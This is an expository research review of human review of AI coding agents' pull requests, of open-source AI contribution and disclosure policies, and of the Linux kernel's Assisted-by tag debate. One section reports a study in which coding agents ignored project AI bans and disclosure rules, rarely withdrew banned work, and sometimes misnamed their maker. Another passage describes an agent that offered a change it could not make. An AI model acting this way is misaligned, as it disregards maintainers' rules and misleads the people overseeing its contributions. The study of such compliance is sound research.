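Much of this research uses AIDev, the dataset in which later studies found AI work among the "human" pull requests. It runs to 1 August 2025 and contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*). It includes comments and reviews for 33,596 of these pull requests, all from repositories with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity).

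*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no review on 20,621 of those 33,596 pull requests, or 61.4%. Of the 12,975 with a review, 58.8% had comments only from AI tools. People commented on 5,350, or 15.9% of all the agents' pull requests.

These figures probably understate human review. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had read and approved it, because they couldn't tell silent approval from neglect. They may also have missed some written reviews. AIDev stores general discussion, formal verdicts such as "approve", and comments on particular lines in separate tables. Their total of 39,122 comments is exactly the size of the discussion table, so they probably left out the 28,875 verdicts and 19,450 line comments. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found a formal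 review on 24.2% of the same pull requests, though that figure counts reviews by people and bots together.

### The same repositories

The 61.4% also needs a comparison, since plenty of human-written changes go unreviewed too. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 agent-written and 5,574 human-written pull requests from repositories that had both. As shares of all the pull requests in each group, their counts come to:

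| Who commented | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any person (the two rows above) | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In these repositories, people were about as likely to comment on the 2,896 pull requests from agents as on the 1,718 from people. The headline figure comes mostly from other repositories, where 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced the AIDev dataset, drew the human-written sample from popular repositories with at least 500 stars. In a smaller project, the developer who started the agent may be the only person available to review its work.

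Some of the gap in human-only review, 5.7% against 16.5%, may reflect agents replying to their reviewers. Li and colleagues illustrate their dataset with a pull request by Copilot on which a person comments, and Copilot makes the change and replies. If Duma and colleagues counted such replies as AI comments, as their categories suggest, this pull request would fall under "people and AI" although only a person reviewed it.

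Duma and colleagues also sorted the comments by content, using text-matching rules that agreed with manual labels for 96.5% of 800 comments. On agents' pull requests, 25.9% of people's comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated systems, people left 43 comments per 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones.

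That is the clearest sign in the data that agents' work gets less human feedback, but it doesn't prove that people read it less carefully. A reviewer who tells Copilot to fix a date check has found the same problem as one who asks Ana about it, but only the comment to Ana would count as review. The remaining comments include "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which people may write without reading any of the code.

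### Longer conversations about agents' code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 code review conversations from 300 GitHub projects, each attached to particular lines of a change and dating from 2022 to November 2025. AI tools started more than half of them. A person reviewed an agent's code in only 6,519 (2.3%). Those conversations had 11.8% more comments than the ones in which a person reviewed human-written code, which averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations.

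Longer conversations, which include the agent's own replies, could mean that reviewers take more care with AI code, that the code is worse, or that agents are tiresome to deal with. In one 16-comment exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its change into a separate pull request. The agent promised to create one, then replied that it couldn't, and the reviewer asked it to mention such limits before making offers.

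The comments don't clearly show that reviewers took extra care with agents' work. Reviewers asked about the purpose or reasoning of the code in 17% of their opening comments on agents' work, compared with 31% on people's. They were also much more likely on agents' work to request a change without asking a question or naming a weakness (32.6% against 11.7%), which fits the instructions Duma and colleagues found.

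Conversations about agents' code were also less likely to end in a related change straight after the human review (17.5%, against 47.6% for human-written code). Zhong and colleagues counted a change only if the pull request was eventually merged, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the extra discussion achieves little. If maintainers reject more of the agents' pull requests, the agents' figure falls even when they did everything the reviewer asked.

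The extra comments also don't show that the code was worse. Worse code should lead reviewers to start more conversations about each change, but the 11.8% measures only the length of each conversation. Studies of total comments have conflicting results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports more comments per pull request for four of the five agents than for people. In the GitHub data analyzed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, 50.2% of agents' pull requests had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's.

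### Approval and merging

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, compared 1,059 agent-written and 953 human-written pull requests from five repositories in the first half of 2025. Almost all the agents' pull requests came from Devin. Projects merged 41% of them and 80% of the human-written ones, but this doesn't mean that reviewers were twice as hard on the agent:

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
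|---|---|---|
| Approved by someone other than the author | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Reviewers approved fewer of Devin's changes, but much of the difference in merge rates comes from people merging their own work without approval, which Devin rarely did. A low merge rate for agents' changes can therefore mean that a project controls them more tightly than its own developers' changes, even if reviewers judge both by the same standard.

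Qi and colleagues also found that reviews posted from human accounts aren't always written by humans. In one of the five repositories, crewAI, a maintainer's account had posted automatic reviews on 220 of the 283 agent-written pull requests. The comments said that AI agents had made the reviews, but a study that sorts comments by account would count them as human. On 162 of those 220 pull requests, the automatic review was the only comment from anyone but the author.

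### Is human review becoming more common?

Many AI agents' pull requests are merged almost immediately. Russo found that, among the 33,596 agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset, 57.7% of those merged were merged within six minutes of opening. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 9.6% of the agents' and 2.9% of the people's were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. Some developers will have read the agent's code in their editor before opening the pull request, which GitHub doesn't record.

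More recent data suggest that the 61.4% figure is out of date. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* follows 2,860 repositories to February 2026. The share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the figure of about 14% for human-written ones. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours for agent-written changes, and from five hours to eight for human-written ones.

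Whether an AI-written change got independent review depends on whether its author is the AI or the person who started it. On average, the pull request's author was the only person in the discussion for 40.1% of a project's agent-written changes and 21.5% of its human-written ones. These figures count the person who started the agent as the author of its changes. Levin and Rostedt both reviewed Levin's hash-table patch if the model was its author, but only Rostedt did if Levin was. In the same records, independent review is more common for AI code than for human code if the AI is the author, and less common if the person is.

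Individual reviewers may also become less thorough with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and line comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but the agents may instead have improved over the seven months studied, which would make it reasonable to approve more and comment less.

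Human review may be declining in some fields regardless of who wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines of code have roughly halved since early 2024 in merged pull requests from open-source AI research projects.

### Defects after merging

If agents' changes got too little review, more of them might cause trouble later. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for signs that developers had reverted (undone) a change within 90 days of merging it, and found them in 11.5% of people's changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for the other three agents did not differ detectably from the rate for people.

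Codex had the lowest revert rate and the fewest review records, which cover 5.4% of its pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. Developers may give Codex easier tasks, or check its work before they open the pull request, so these figures don't show that review is useless. Kraishan's measure is also rough because it is based on revert-like messages in later commits to the file that the pull request changed most, and some of those commits may have undone somebody else's work.

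Counting reverts also misses flaws that nobody notices. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make a program faster. Fourteen altered what the program did with no mention of it in the description, and ten of those failed or gave different results on inputs the code was supposed to handle. One replaced a simple search with a faster method that missed any key inserted in descending order. Levin's patch had a less serious version of the same flaw, an unmentioned change that passed review. Qi and colleagues did not rerun human-written changes, though, so people's optimisations may have similar problems.

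### Why the records can't isolate the label's effect

Agents' pull requests differ from people's in purpose and size as well as in label. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) notes that maintainers assign Copilot existing issues, while Devin can explore a codebase and select tasks. In Kraishan's data, the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for the median human one. Whether a change gets reviewed also depends on the task. Among projects that merged some changes without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. An agent that mostly writes tests would therefore seem to get little review even if reviewers ignored labels.

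Comparing each person's AI-assisted work with their other work removes some of these differences. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged fewer of the pull requests that people made with Claude Code than of the same people's other work. But people choose which tasks to give the agent, so the two sets of work may still differ.

The datasets also don't record what the reviewer saw. According to Russo, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the developer's own account, and these three agents produced 71% of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev. The researchers labelled these changes as agent-written, but reviewers saw a person's name at the top and may not have known that an agent was involved.

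The human-written group contains some AI work. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from AIDev's human sample after finding a bot's account name or an AI tool's name in the description and checking each by hand. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) gives the size of that sample as 6,618, so about 16% of it was mislabelled. The search would have missed AI work that left no such trace. Yu and colleagues compared their reviewers' approvals with those for 6,618 human-written pull requests, apparently the same sample before the clean-up. Zhong and colleagues kept everything from a human account in the human group, even when the author had disclosed AI help. Counting AI work as human-written makes differences between the groups look smaller, as missing labels do.

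Two pull requests in crewAI allow a nearly fair comparison because they made the same change. Devin opened the first, which deleted two lines that were duplicating results in the text sent to a language model. It received the automatic review within two minutes but no approval, and Devin closed it eight days later for inactivity. Four weeks after that, a developer opened a pull request that deleted the same two lines. Another contributor approved it in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. The difference can't be due to the code. A low opinion of AI might explain it, but the developer could also ask a colleague for a review and then merge the change, while Devin's pull request may have had nobody to do either.

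## Why do some projects ban AI code, some require disclosure and some forbid it?

Projects increasingly set written rules on whether contributors may submit AI-written changes and what they must tell reviewers about them. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories for such policies, added policies from 36 well-known projects and organisations, and classified 281 policies in all. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Nearly half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6% explicitly make it optional, and the rest give no guidance on disclosure. Projects have many reasons for these rules, several of which have little to do with helping reviewers find defects.

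The percentages cover only the 245 repositories, out of 2,000, that had a policy. They will also go out of date quickly. Of the 92 files devoted to AI policy that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 were new in 2026 and about half had already been revised. An earlier paper, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI. The rise to 83.3% doesn't show that projects are relaxing their rules, because the later sample covers more projects and the researchers sorted the policies differently.

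### What contributors have to do

Zig, a programming language, accepts no LLM-written patches. Servo, a browser engine, refuses anything generated by LLMs "or other probabilistic tools". QEMU, which lets one kind of computer imitate another, declines contributions that its maintainers believe include or derive from AI output. Open Source Says No, an index of projects that ban AI contributions, confirmed all three bans on 12 October 2026. GCC, a widely used set of compilers, adopted a narrower ban in July. According to *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026), GCC declines "legally significant" AI-written contributions, meaning those of roughly 15 lines or more, but its maintainers may accept AI-written tests.

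A few projects have stopped taking pull requests from outsiders. Ladybird, a web browser, accepts them only from its maintainers, though *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cautions that AI may not be the only reason. PocketBase, a ready-made server for apps, blames "LLM spam" for its temporary ban on outside pull requests. GitHub can automatically enforce limits on who submits pull requests, but not a ban on AI code.

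The Deno project, which makes a program for running JavaScript outside the browser, requires contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request description. It doesn't penalize AI use, but it rejects pull requests if it suspects undisclosed use. The Nextcloud file-sharing project asks for a declaration in the pull request description and an "Assisted-by" trailer on every commit with AI-assisted content. This helps with both review and later searches for AI-assisted code.

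Python's developers appreciate disclosure but don't require it. Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, took a similar position in a vote that ended on 28 August 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*). The winning option encourages disclosure and makes the person who submits a change responsible for its quality, correctness and licensing. Under this option, uploading AI output without human review is outside normal practice, and contributors should not give outside AI services confidential material, such as unpublished security bugs, without authorisation. Pogorelec points out that reviewers still have only the change itself to judge by.

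Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, lets contributors use LLMs but makes them remove "any LLM co-author tags" and take full ownership of every line. attrs, another Python library, also bars AI tools from the "Co-authored-by" line. Neither rule appears to forbid mentioning the model in the pull request description.

Projects also change their policies. In August 2026, Hora and colleagues recorded that Meilisearch, a search engine, required contributors to disclose any use of generative AI. By 11 November, Open Source Says No was quoting a ban from the file that had contained this requirement. The ban covers code, tests, documentation and comments, but only in external contributions, so the company's own developers may still use AI. An undated copy of Meilisearch's *Contributing*, the guide for its JavaScript client, allows AI-assisted code if the contributor discloses it, so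 the ban may not extend to all the company's projects. NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, instead removed its ban and added guidance for coding agents.

### No common form

Projects that want disclosure differ on where contributors should put it and what it should include. In the survey by Hora and colleagues, 68 policies specify the pull request description and 28 the commit message. A description of how the contributor used AI is listed in 56 policies, the tool's name in 40, the extent of its use in 16 and the model's version in only nine.

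These disclosure requirements help reviewers more than people who later search for a particular model's code, since few policies require a permanent record of the model's version. But even reviewers learn little, because few policies require contributors to say how much of the change the AI wrote. Some projects now ask for the level of AI involvement. Kornia, a computer-vision library, has contributors choose between human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated, and promises not to punish anyone for choosing wrongly between the last two.

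The same commit can follow one project's rules and break another's. Many coding agents credit themselves with a "Co-authored-by" trailer. Kafka, a system for moving data between programs, accepts that trailer as disclosure. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, requires "Assisted-by" and forbids "Co-authored-by", and Requests makes contributors delete the agent's credit. Kafka's rule conflicts with the guidance of its own foundation, Apache, which reserves "Co-authored-by" for people. The analyst firm RedMonk reviewed the policies of 86 organisations and also found incompatible conventions for commit tags.

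### Which reasons concern review?

*You can contribute if you* (2026) analysed 209 policies and collected the reasons behind 42 bans and 34 policies that allow AI under conditions. Robles and German used Claude for a first classification, then checked every case by hand. Projects that permit AI without conditions gave no reasons.

| Reason | Projects with a ban (of 42) | Projects with conditions (of 34) |
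|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | 34 | 30 |
| Quality of the code | 33 | 34 |
| Contributors must understand their changes | not listed | 34 |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | 9 |
| Contributors can't honestly sign off | 15 | not listed |
| Trust and conversation between people | 15 | 14 |
| Newcomers' learning | 14 | 12 |
| Ethics, such as energy use and training without consent | 8 | not listed |
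| Security | 3 | not listed |

Robles and German chose projects for variety, so the counts show which reasons recur but not how common they are across open source. The categories are also rough, because some quotations that illustrate bans come from projects, such as the terminal program Ghostty, that accept AI under conditions.

Reviewers' time is the most common reason for a ban. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) estimates that after developers adopted AI, 294 repositories together received about 520 more pull requests a week than expected, or just under two each. Among people who contributed only once, the share of pull requests merged was about 18% lower than expected. This reason concerns how much maintainers have to review, not how they should read a particular change. A label saves them time only if they use it to reject, postpone or reassign the change. Few projects rely on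 labels for this. Of the 188 measures against low-value AI contributions that Hora and colleagues counted, 91 involved closing pull requests with little or no review, 39 involved banning or blocking users, and four involved labelling the pull request.

Zig's team argues that reviewing someone's first patch is an investment, because some of the people reviewers teach become regular contributors. If a model wrote the patch, the submitter may learn very little from the reviewer's comments. Suppose reviewers spend two hours on each of 20 first patches, and one of the 20 submitters stays and later saves them 100 hours of work. The reviewers come out 60 hours ahead. If AI triples the number of first patches but still only one submitter stays, they spend 120 hours to save the same 100 and would have done better to fix the bugs themselves.

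Zig bans AI for everyone, although this argument applies mainly to newcomers. LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, instead forbids AI on issues labelled "good first issue", which it reserves for people learning the code. Ghostty exempts its maintainers from its AI rules because they have already earned trust.

Copyright is a legal concern for the project because a model may reproduce code from its training data, and the contributor usually can't tell whether it has. That makes it hard for contributors to honestly certify their right to submit the code under the Developer's Certificate of Origin. RedMonk names QEMU among the projects that approach AI through this certificate. A more careful review can't settle whether code was copied, because copied code may work perfectly.

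Rules based on copyright can also miss changes that a reviewer would want to know about. For GCC, copyright starts to matter at about 15 lines, and Godot, a game engine, presumes that changes under 15 lines are trivial. Levin's hash-table patch added seven lines, so it would probably have needed no special treatment under a rule with that threshold, even though its maintainer overlooked the deletion in it.

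The European Union's AI Act probably comes closest of any law to requiring that AI-written source code be marked, but it doesn't clearly require this. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, starting in August 2026 under the Act as adopted in 2024. The article doesn't specify whether "text" includes source code. Even if it does, the duty falls on the company that provides the model, not on the contributor who submits the code, and tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. People who publish AI-written text must disclose this only if the text informs the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A pull request would rarely be published for that purpose, so contributors who hide their use of AI are unlikely to break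 this law, though they may break a project's or employer's rules.

Wanting a person to be accountable leads some projects to require disclosure and others to forbid it. In the survey by Hora and colleagues, 43.4% of policies make the human contributor responsible for the change. Some of those projects want disclosure so that they can ask the contributor about the AI's part. The Requests project wants the AI's name removed so that only a person appears as the author. ClickHouse, a database, doesn't require disclosure because it considers AI a normal tool, like a keyboard. Robles and German argue that disclosure is useful for transparency but doesn't show that the contributor understands the change and will maintain it.

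The kernel's developers recently dropped their requirement to name the model because they didn't want to give AI products free advertising. A generic "AI-assisted" label avoids this and gives reviewers nearly as much information, but people can't use it to search for a particular model's work.

Other projects do want disclosure to help reviewers. Maintainers of ESLint, a tool that finds problems in JavaScript, say it helps them "perform appropriate reviews", and maintainers of Envoy, which routes network traffic, say reviewers often find it useful. Members of Linebender, a group that develops graphics libraries, have found that people overestimate how well they understand an agent's code when the agent took much of the initiative. They therefore want to look harder at code that the contributor only read, even if the contributor double-checked it, than at code the contributor wrote.

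That is a good reason to ask for the label, but the label only helps if reviewers act on it, and experiments so far have not shown that labels help reviewers find more defects. The disclosure would also have to be more precise than most projects require, because a Linebender reviewer can't tell from "I used Claude" whether the contributor or the agent made the decisions.

Rules about conversation may matter more to a reviewer than rules about code. In the larger survey, 14.9% of the policies forbid AI-written code, while 27.8% forbid AI in communication such as comments and replies to reviewers. If Ben asks Ana why her function charges late fees after 30 days and she pastes in a chatbot's answer, he can't tell whether she understands the function. Robles and German found a similar distinction for bug reports. NumPy and SciPy, two scientific Python libraries, accept disclosed AI code but not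 AI-written issue descriptions. Maintainers can test code, but a convincing report of a bug that doesn't exist wastes their time because someone has to try to reproduce it.

### Does honest disclosure earn distrust?

In July 2026, the developers of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, argued over a policy promoted by Julian Ospald under which contributors would label patches made with substantial LLM help. Moritz Angermann (2026) had no objection to attribution but thought the policy created the wrong incentives. He argued that contributors who admitted using an LLM would face stricter review, those who hid it would get an ordinary review unless someone found out, and those who hadn't used one might still face accusations. In another message, he wrote, deliberately exaggerating, that the policy amounted to telling people who use AI "we think less of you".

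Ospald replied that the policy did not require stricter review. Ospald said developers had always told reviewers when they copied code from elsewhere, which gave reviewers useful context. But Ospald also admitted distrusting patches written with heavy LLM assistance and not believing authors who insist that they know what they are doing. A label would let a reviewer with that view "just walk away" and leave the patch to someone else. Ospald thought this would also protect the contributor, because a hostile reviewer would not decide what happened to the patch. Angermann answered that the policy moved the project away from assuming good faith.

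Ospald proposes using the label to choose the reviewer, a use that the experiments did not test. This could spare both sides a pointless argument. But suppose six people can review Ana's labelled patch and four of them refuse AI-assisted work. The other two must then review every labelled patch, and Ana will probably wait longer than someone who used AI and didn't mention it. She would have a reason to hide her use of AI even if nobody reviewed her code more strictly.

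How much distrust a contributor meets depends on the project. Engineers at Microsoft did not detectably rate authors lower for using AI, whereas Ospald rejects heavily AI-assisted patches in personal projects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 people with experience of code review and found that they generally did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a change. Respondents were describing hypothetical situations as well as their past behavior, so they may be less lenient in actual reviews than their answers suggest.

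Deno tries to correct the incentive to hide AI use by punishing concealment rather than the use itself. This works only if maintainers can recognise undisclosed AI code, which neither people nor detectors do reliably. Maintainers could also mistake handwritten code for AI code and reject the pull request for lacking a label. Bans create a stronger incentive to hide AI use, because contributors who admit to it get no review at all. Nearly all the AI code submitted to a project with a ban will therefore be unlabelled.

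### Do the rules change what people do?

The most direct evidence comes from a study of 385 AI policies by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026). As Hora and colleagues summarise it, projects that adopted a policy had more engagement from maintainers, more disclosure of AI use and richer interaction during review. According to the summary in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, adoption was also associated with differences in code quality.

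A project will probably get more disclosures once it starts asking for them, so an increase doesn't mean that contributors have changed how they use AI. The scientific Python projects that ask about AI also received more disclosures than the quantum-computing projects, most of which don't ask.

The richer interaction could mean that reviewers examine changes more closely, or that they write more comments asking whether AI wrote the code. Projects may also adopt a policy just when AI contributions are becoming a problem, and maintainers might have become more active then even without one. To show that a policy improves review, researchers would need to compare the defects that reviewers catch before and after its adoption, and do the same for similar projects that had no policy at the time.

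Coding agents also need to see these policies, because they often write both the code and the pull request description. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave agents based on four models real issues from 49 repositories with rules on AI. The agents had access to each project's files, including its rules, and had to produce commits and a pull request description. Without extra prompting, they opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%).

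Where a project required disclosure, the agents disclosed AI use in 17% to 40% of runs, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues then copied the one-sentence rule into the instruction file that agents load automatically. Disclosure rose to between 60% and 77% for three of the four models but did not improve for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The disclosures may still be wrong, as GPT-5.3-Codex often named the wrong company as its maker.

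Bans had almost no effect on the agents. When a project banned AI contributions, no agent declined the work on its own. With the ban copied into the instruction file, GPT-5.5 declined in three of 30 runs and the others never did. Yang and colleagues then told the agents that they had broken the ban and asked them to withdraw their work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied most often, in 23% of runs. Newer models may behave differently, and nobody submitted the code, so in real use a person could still have stopped it. But that person would have to know about the ban, and the agent would probably not have mentioned it.

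## What happened when the Linux kernel required a disclosure tag?

Kernel developers introduced a mandatory AI tag at the start of 2026, simplified it in the summer and agreed in October to drop it. Maintainers still want to know during review whether an LLM helped with a patch, but they no longer want this recorded in the kernel's permanent history. In the debate on public mailing lists, experienced reviewers disagreed about whether the tag helped them, and nobody presented measurements of its effect.

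### Where does disclosure stop making sense?

In July 2025, a month after Levin's talk, Gilbert proposed that contributors add a line such as `Generated-by: Example Tool 2.3` when an automated system had produced a substantial part of a patch. The rule would have covered conventional tools such as Coccinelle as well as LLMs, and contributors would have included the prompt where possible. Gilbert deliberately didn't specify exactly how much help required disclosure.

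Ryabitsev replied that developers had always added automatically formatted code and generated tests without mentioning the tool, and that a tool's name reveals little about how someone used it. He suggested a few sentences in the cover letter instead, perhaps with a standard footer that people could search for in the mailing-list archive. The project returned to the cover-letter idea 15 months later, after trying a tag.

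Rostedt suggested deciding borderline cases by treating the AI as another developer and crediting it whenever a person would deserve credit for the same help. Under that test, Ana would disclose the agent's late-fee function but not a suggested variable name. Developers found it harder to agree on the form of the credit. The kernel's tag for a second author, "Co-developed-by", requires that author's own sign-off, and Cook pointed out that an LLM can't certify anything. Levin tried the tag for an LLM anyway, which amused the senior maintainer Andrew Morton. Corbet reported that David Hildenbrand thought a new tag such as "Assisted-by" would suit better.

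"Assisted-by" avoided the legal problem, but it didn't make the distinction Gilbert had wanted between tools that find problems and tools that write code. Levin had replied that the line was too blurry to define.

Some developers wanted to first decide whether the kernel should accept AI-written patches at all. Vlastimil Babka and Lorenzo Stoakes, who work on memory management, feared that publishing instructions for coding assistants before a policy existed would look like an invitation to submit such patches. Mark Brown expected people to use the tools whatever the policy was, and preferred to encourage them to be honest about it.

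### The rule that shipped with Linux 7.0

Senior kernel developers discussed the question at their annual Maintainers Summit in December 2025. In *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, Levin presented the resulting document as the meeting's consensus. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the document began as a promise to put something in writing, without a commitment to enforce it. The document shipped with Linux 7.0 in April 2026.

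The new section on attribution asked for the agent, its model version and any code analysers, as in this example:

`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

Contributors were not to list basic tools such as compilers and editors in the tag. The Linux kernel documentation also barred AI agents from adding a sign-off, because only a human can certify the Developer's Certificate of Origin. The submitter had to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Corbet later added a warning to the general guide to submitting patches that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work" (*docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*).

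The Linux kernel's documentation gives two reasons for disclosure. The tag's stated purpose is to track the changing role of AI in kernel development, which is of little use to someone reviewing a patch. A companion page, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, gives a reason more relevant to reviewers, which is that their time is scarce and it helps to know which parts of a contribution came from a tool. The guidelines exempt trivial changes and menial tasks, such as correcting spelling.

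They also made disclosure risky, because contributors who disclosed AI use could expect ordinary treatment at best. According to the summary in TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*, a maintainer could treat a tool-assisted series like any other, ask for extra testing, review it later than other work, or reject it without a detailed review.

### How many patches carried the tag?

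Corbet published three counts of commits with an "Assisted-by" tag. The first two come from Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, and the third from a Corbet message of 1 July:

| Commits counted | With the tag | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0, released on 12 April 2026 | 31 of 14,251 | 0.2% |
| Changes waiting for 7.1 at about that date | 105 of more than 12,000 | under 0.9% |
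| First test version of 7.2 | 706 | about 5% |

The share of tagged patches grew quickly, but nobody can tell from these numbers whether contributors were using LLMs more or disclosing it more. Corbet was sure that many were ignoring the rule, and asked the list what the real share of LLM-assisted patches might be. With 5% of patches tagged, about half of the LLM-assisted patches carried the tag if the real share was 10%, but only one in ten did if it was 50%. The 5% is close to the disclosure rate of the median scientific Python project whose pull request form asks about AI.

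The counts also exclude tags that maintainers removed before applying patches, because those tags never entered the kernel's history. Corbet wrote in July that at least one maintainer was doing this. Such a maintainer might still have used the tags while reviewing.

In September, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, joked that everyone would blame AI for an unusually large test version of Linux 7.3. TNW counted 615 commits in it and noted that nobody had published how many carried the tag. That number would not have explained the size anyway, because a person may write the fix for a bug that an AI tool found. In August, Torvalds had attributed the growing number of fixes partly to AI tools that review existing code. Jori Koolstra, a kernel contributor, had asked in July whether people were supposed to tag those tools too.

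### "What do you intend to do with this information?"

The July dispute began because Koolstra had read the document and followed its rule, adding the model's name to some clean-up commits. On 1 July Christian Brauner, who maintains the code shared by the kernel's file systems, proposed changing the document. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Brauner (2026) complained that the kernel's history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies, and couldn't see what anyone gained from the details. He would have preferred to drop the disclosure requirement completely, but as a compromise he suggested the line `Assisted-by: LLM`, which would still let reviewers identify LLM-generated work if they wanted to examine it more closely.

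Corbet replied that, as he remembered it, the tag included the model's name so that developers could find its commits after a copyright ruling or the discovery of a security flaw typical of its code. He wouldn't guess whether either use would be worthwhile. He was more concerned that so many people ignored the rule, and wanted the project to either enforce it or drop it.

The next day Jeff Layton, another file-system maintainer, posted a patch that deleted the rule (Layton, 2026, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*). He gave three reasons: not everyone followed the rule, it advertised proprietary products, and it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information.

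Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases and much of the driver code, asked Layton not to do this. He wrote that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas, and that he didn't mind if people made up the model's name as long as he knew an LLM was involved. Layton then asked whether he would use that information to give tagged patches extra review, to ignore them, or to gather statistics.

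Kroah-Hartman answered that he didn't care about statistics. He wanted the tag to show that a patch "needs to be evaluated differently than if it was made only by a person". Pinchart similarly used the information to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it, but he would accept any readable statement made when the patch was submitted.

Kroah-Hartman's testimony is better than Rostedt's, because he was describing tagged patches he had received, while Rostedt was describing a patch he wished someone had tagged. But in his replies, Kroah-Hartman doesn't describe what he did differently or mention a defect he found as a result. The students in the brain-scanner experiment also held strong views about machine-written patches, yet treated them much like any others. Pinchart's second use, setting priorities, is more plausible, because it can save a maintainer time even if it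 doesn't help anyone find more bugs.

Stoakes gave a reason for disclosure that none of the experiments tested. In Stoakes's experience, asking whether someone used an LLM is awkward and can upset people, and the maintainer can get to the point much faster when the contributor has already mentioned it. Stoakes also rejected Layton's first argument, because people break every kernel rule and nobody proposes abolishing them all.

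A reviewer who reads a tagged patch learns the same thing from the tag whether 5% or 95% of other contributors comply. Incomplete compliance is a serious problem, though, for comparing bug rates with and without LLMs, which Stoakes also hoped to do. Kernel developers could attempt this comparison because a bug fix normally carries a "Fixes" trailer that identifies the commit that introduced the bug. But Brauner had observed that few people outside the core contributors disclosed their use of AI. The tagged commits would then come mostly from experienced developers, and the untagged ones would include a lot of undisclosed AI work, so AI-assisted code would probably look safer than it is.

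Even a fair comparison of bug rates would not show whether the tag improved review. Neither side in July had tested that, and the two sides argued from their own differing experiences.

### Enforcement and trust

Babka thought the rule could not work because nobody could enforce it. A contributor can deny using an LLM even when a patch shows many signs of it, and he believed this had happened in memory management, though he had no proof. In his view, the rule therefore penalises only the people who disclose, so they will stop disclosing. He wanted to drop the tag and let maintainers give low priority to anything they judged to be AI slop, without worrying that others would call them irresponsible.

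Pinchart replied that concealment can hurt contributors too. Kernel development depends on trust, and a contributor who deceives maintainers can expect them to demand more of future patches or reject them outright. He couldn't say whether disclosure or concealment carried the larger penalty, but hoped that most people who knew about the rule would follow it. He added that if LLMs save as much time as their supporters claim, a small delay in review shouldn't put anyone off.

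Stoakes had tried to apply the penalty that Pinchart described. In a case where he considered the evidence overwhelming, he had told a contributor that they would have to rebuild trust. Other developers disagreed with him, and a long, draining argument followed. A penalty for concealment is a weak deterrent if maintainers can't agree on when to apply it. Stoakes expected the kernel to end up giving newcomers no trust until they had earned it, which he disliked but thought the project might need to do in order to survive.

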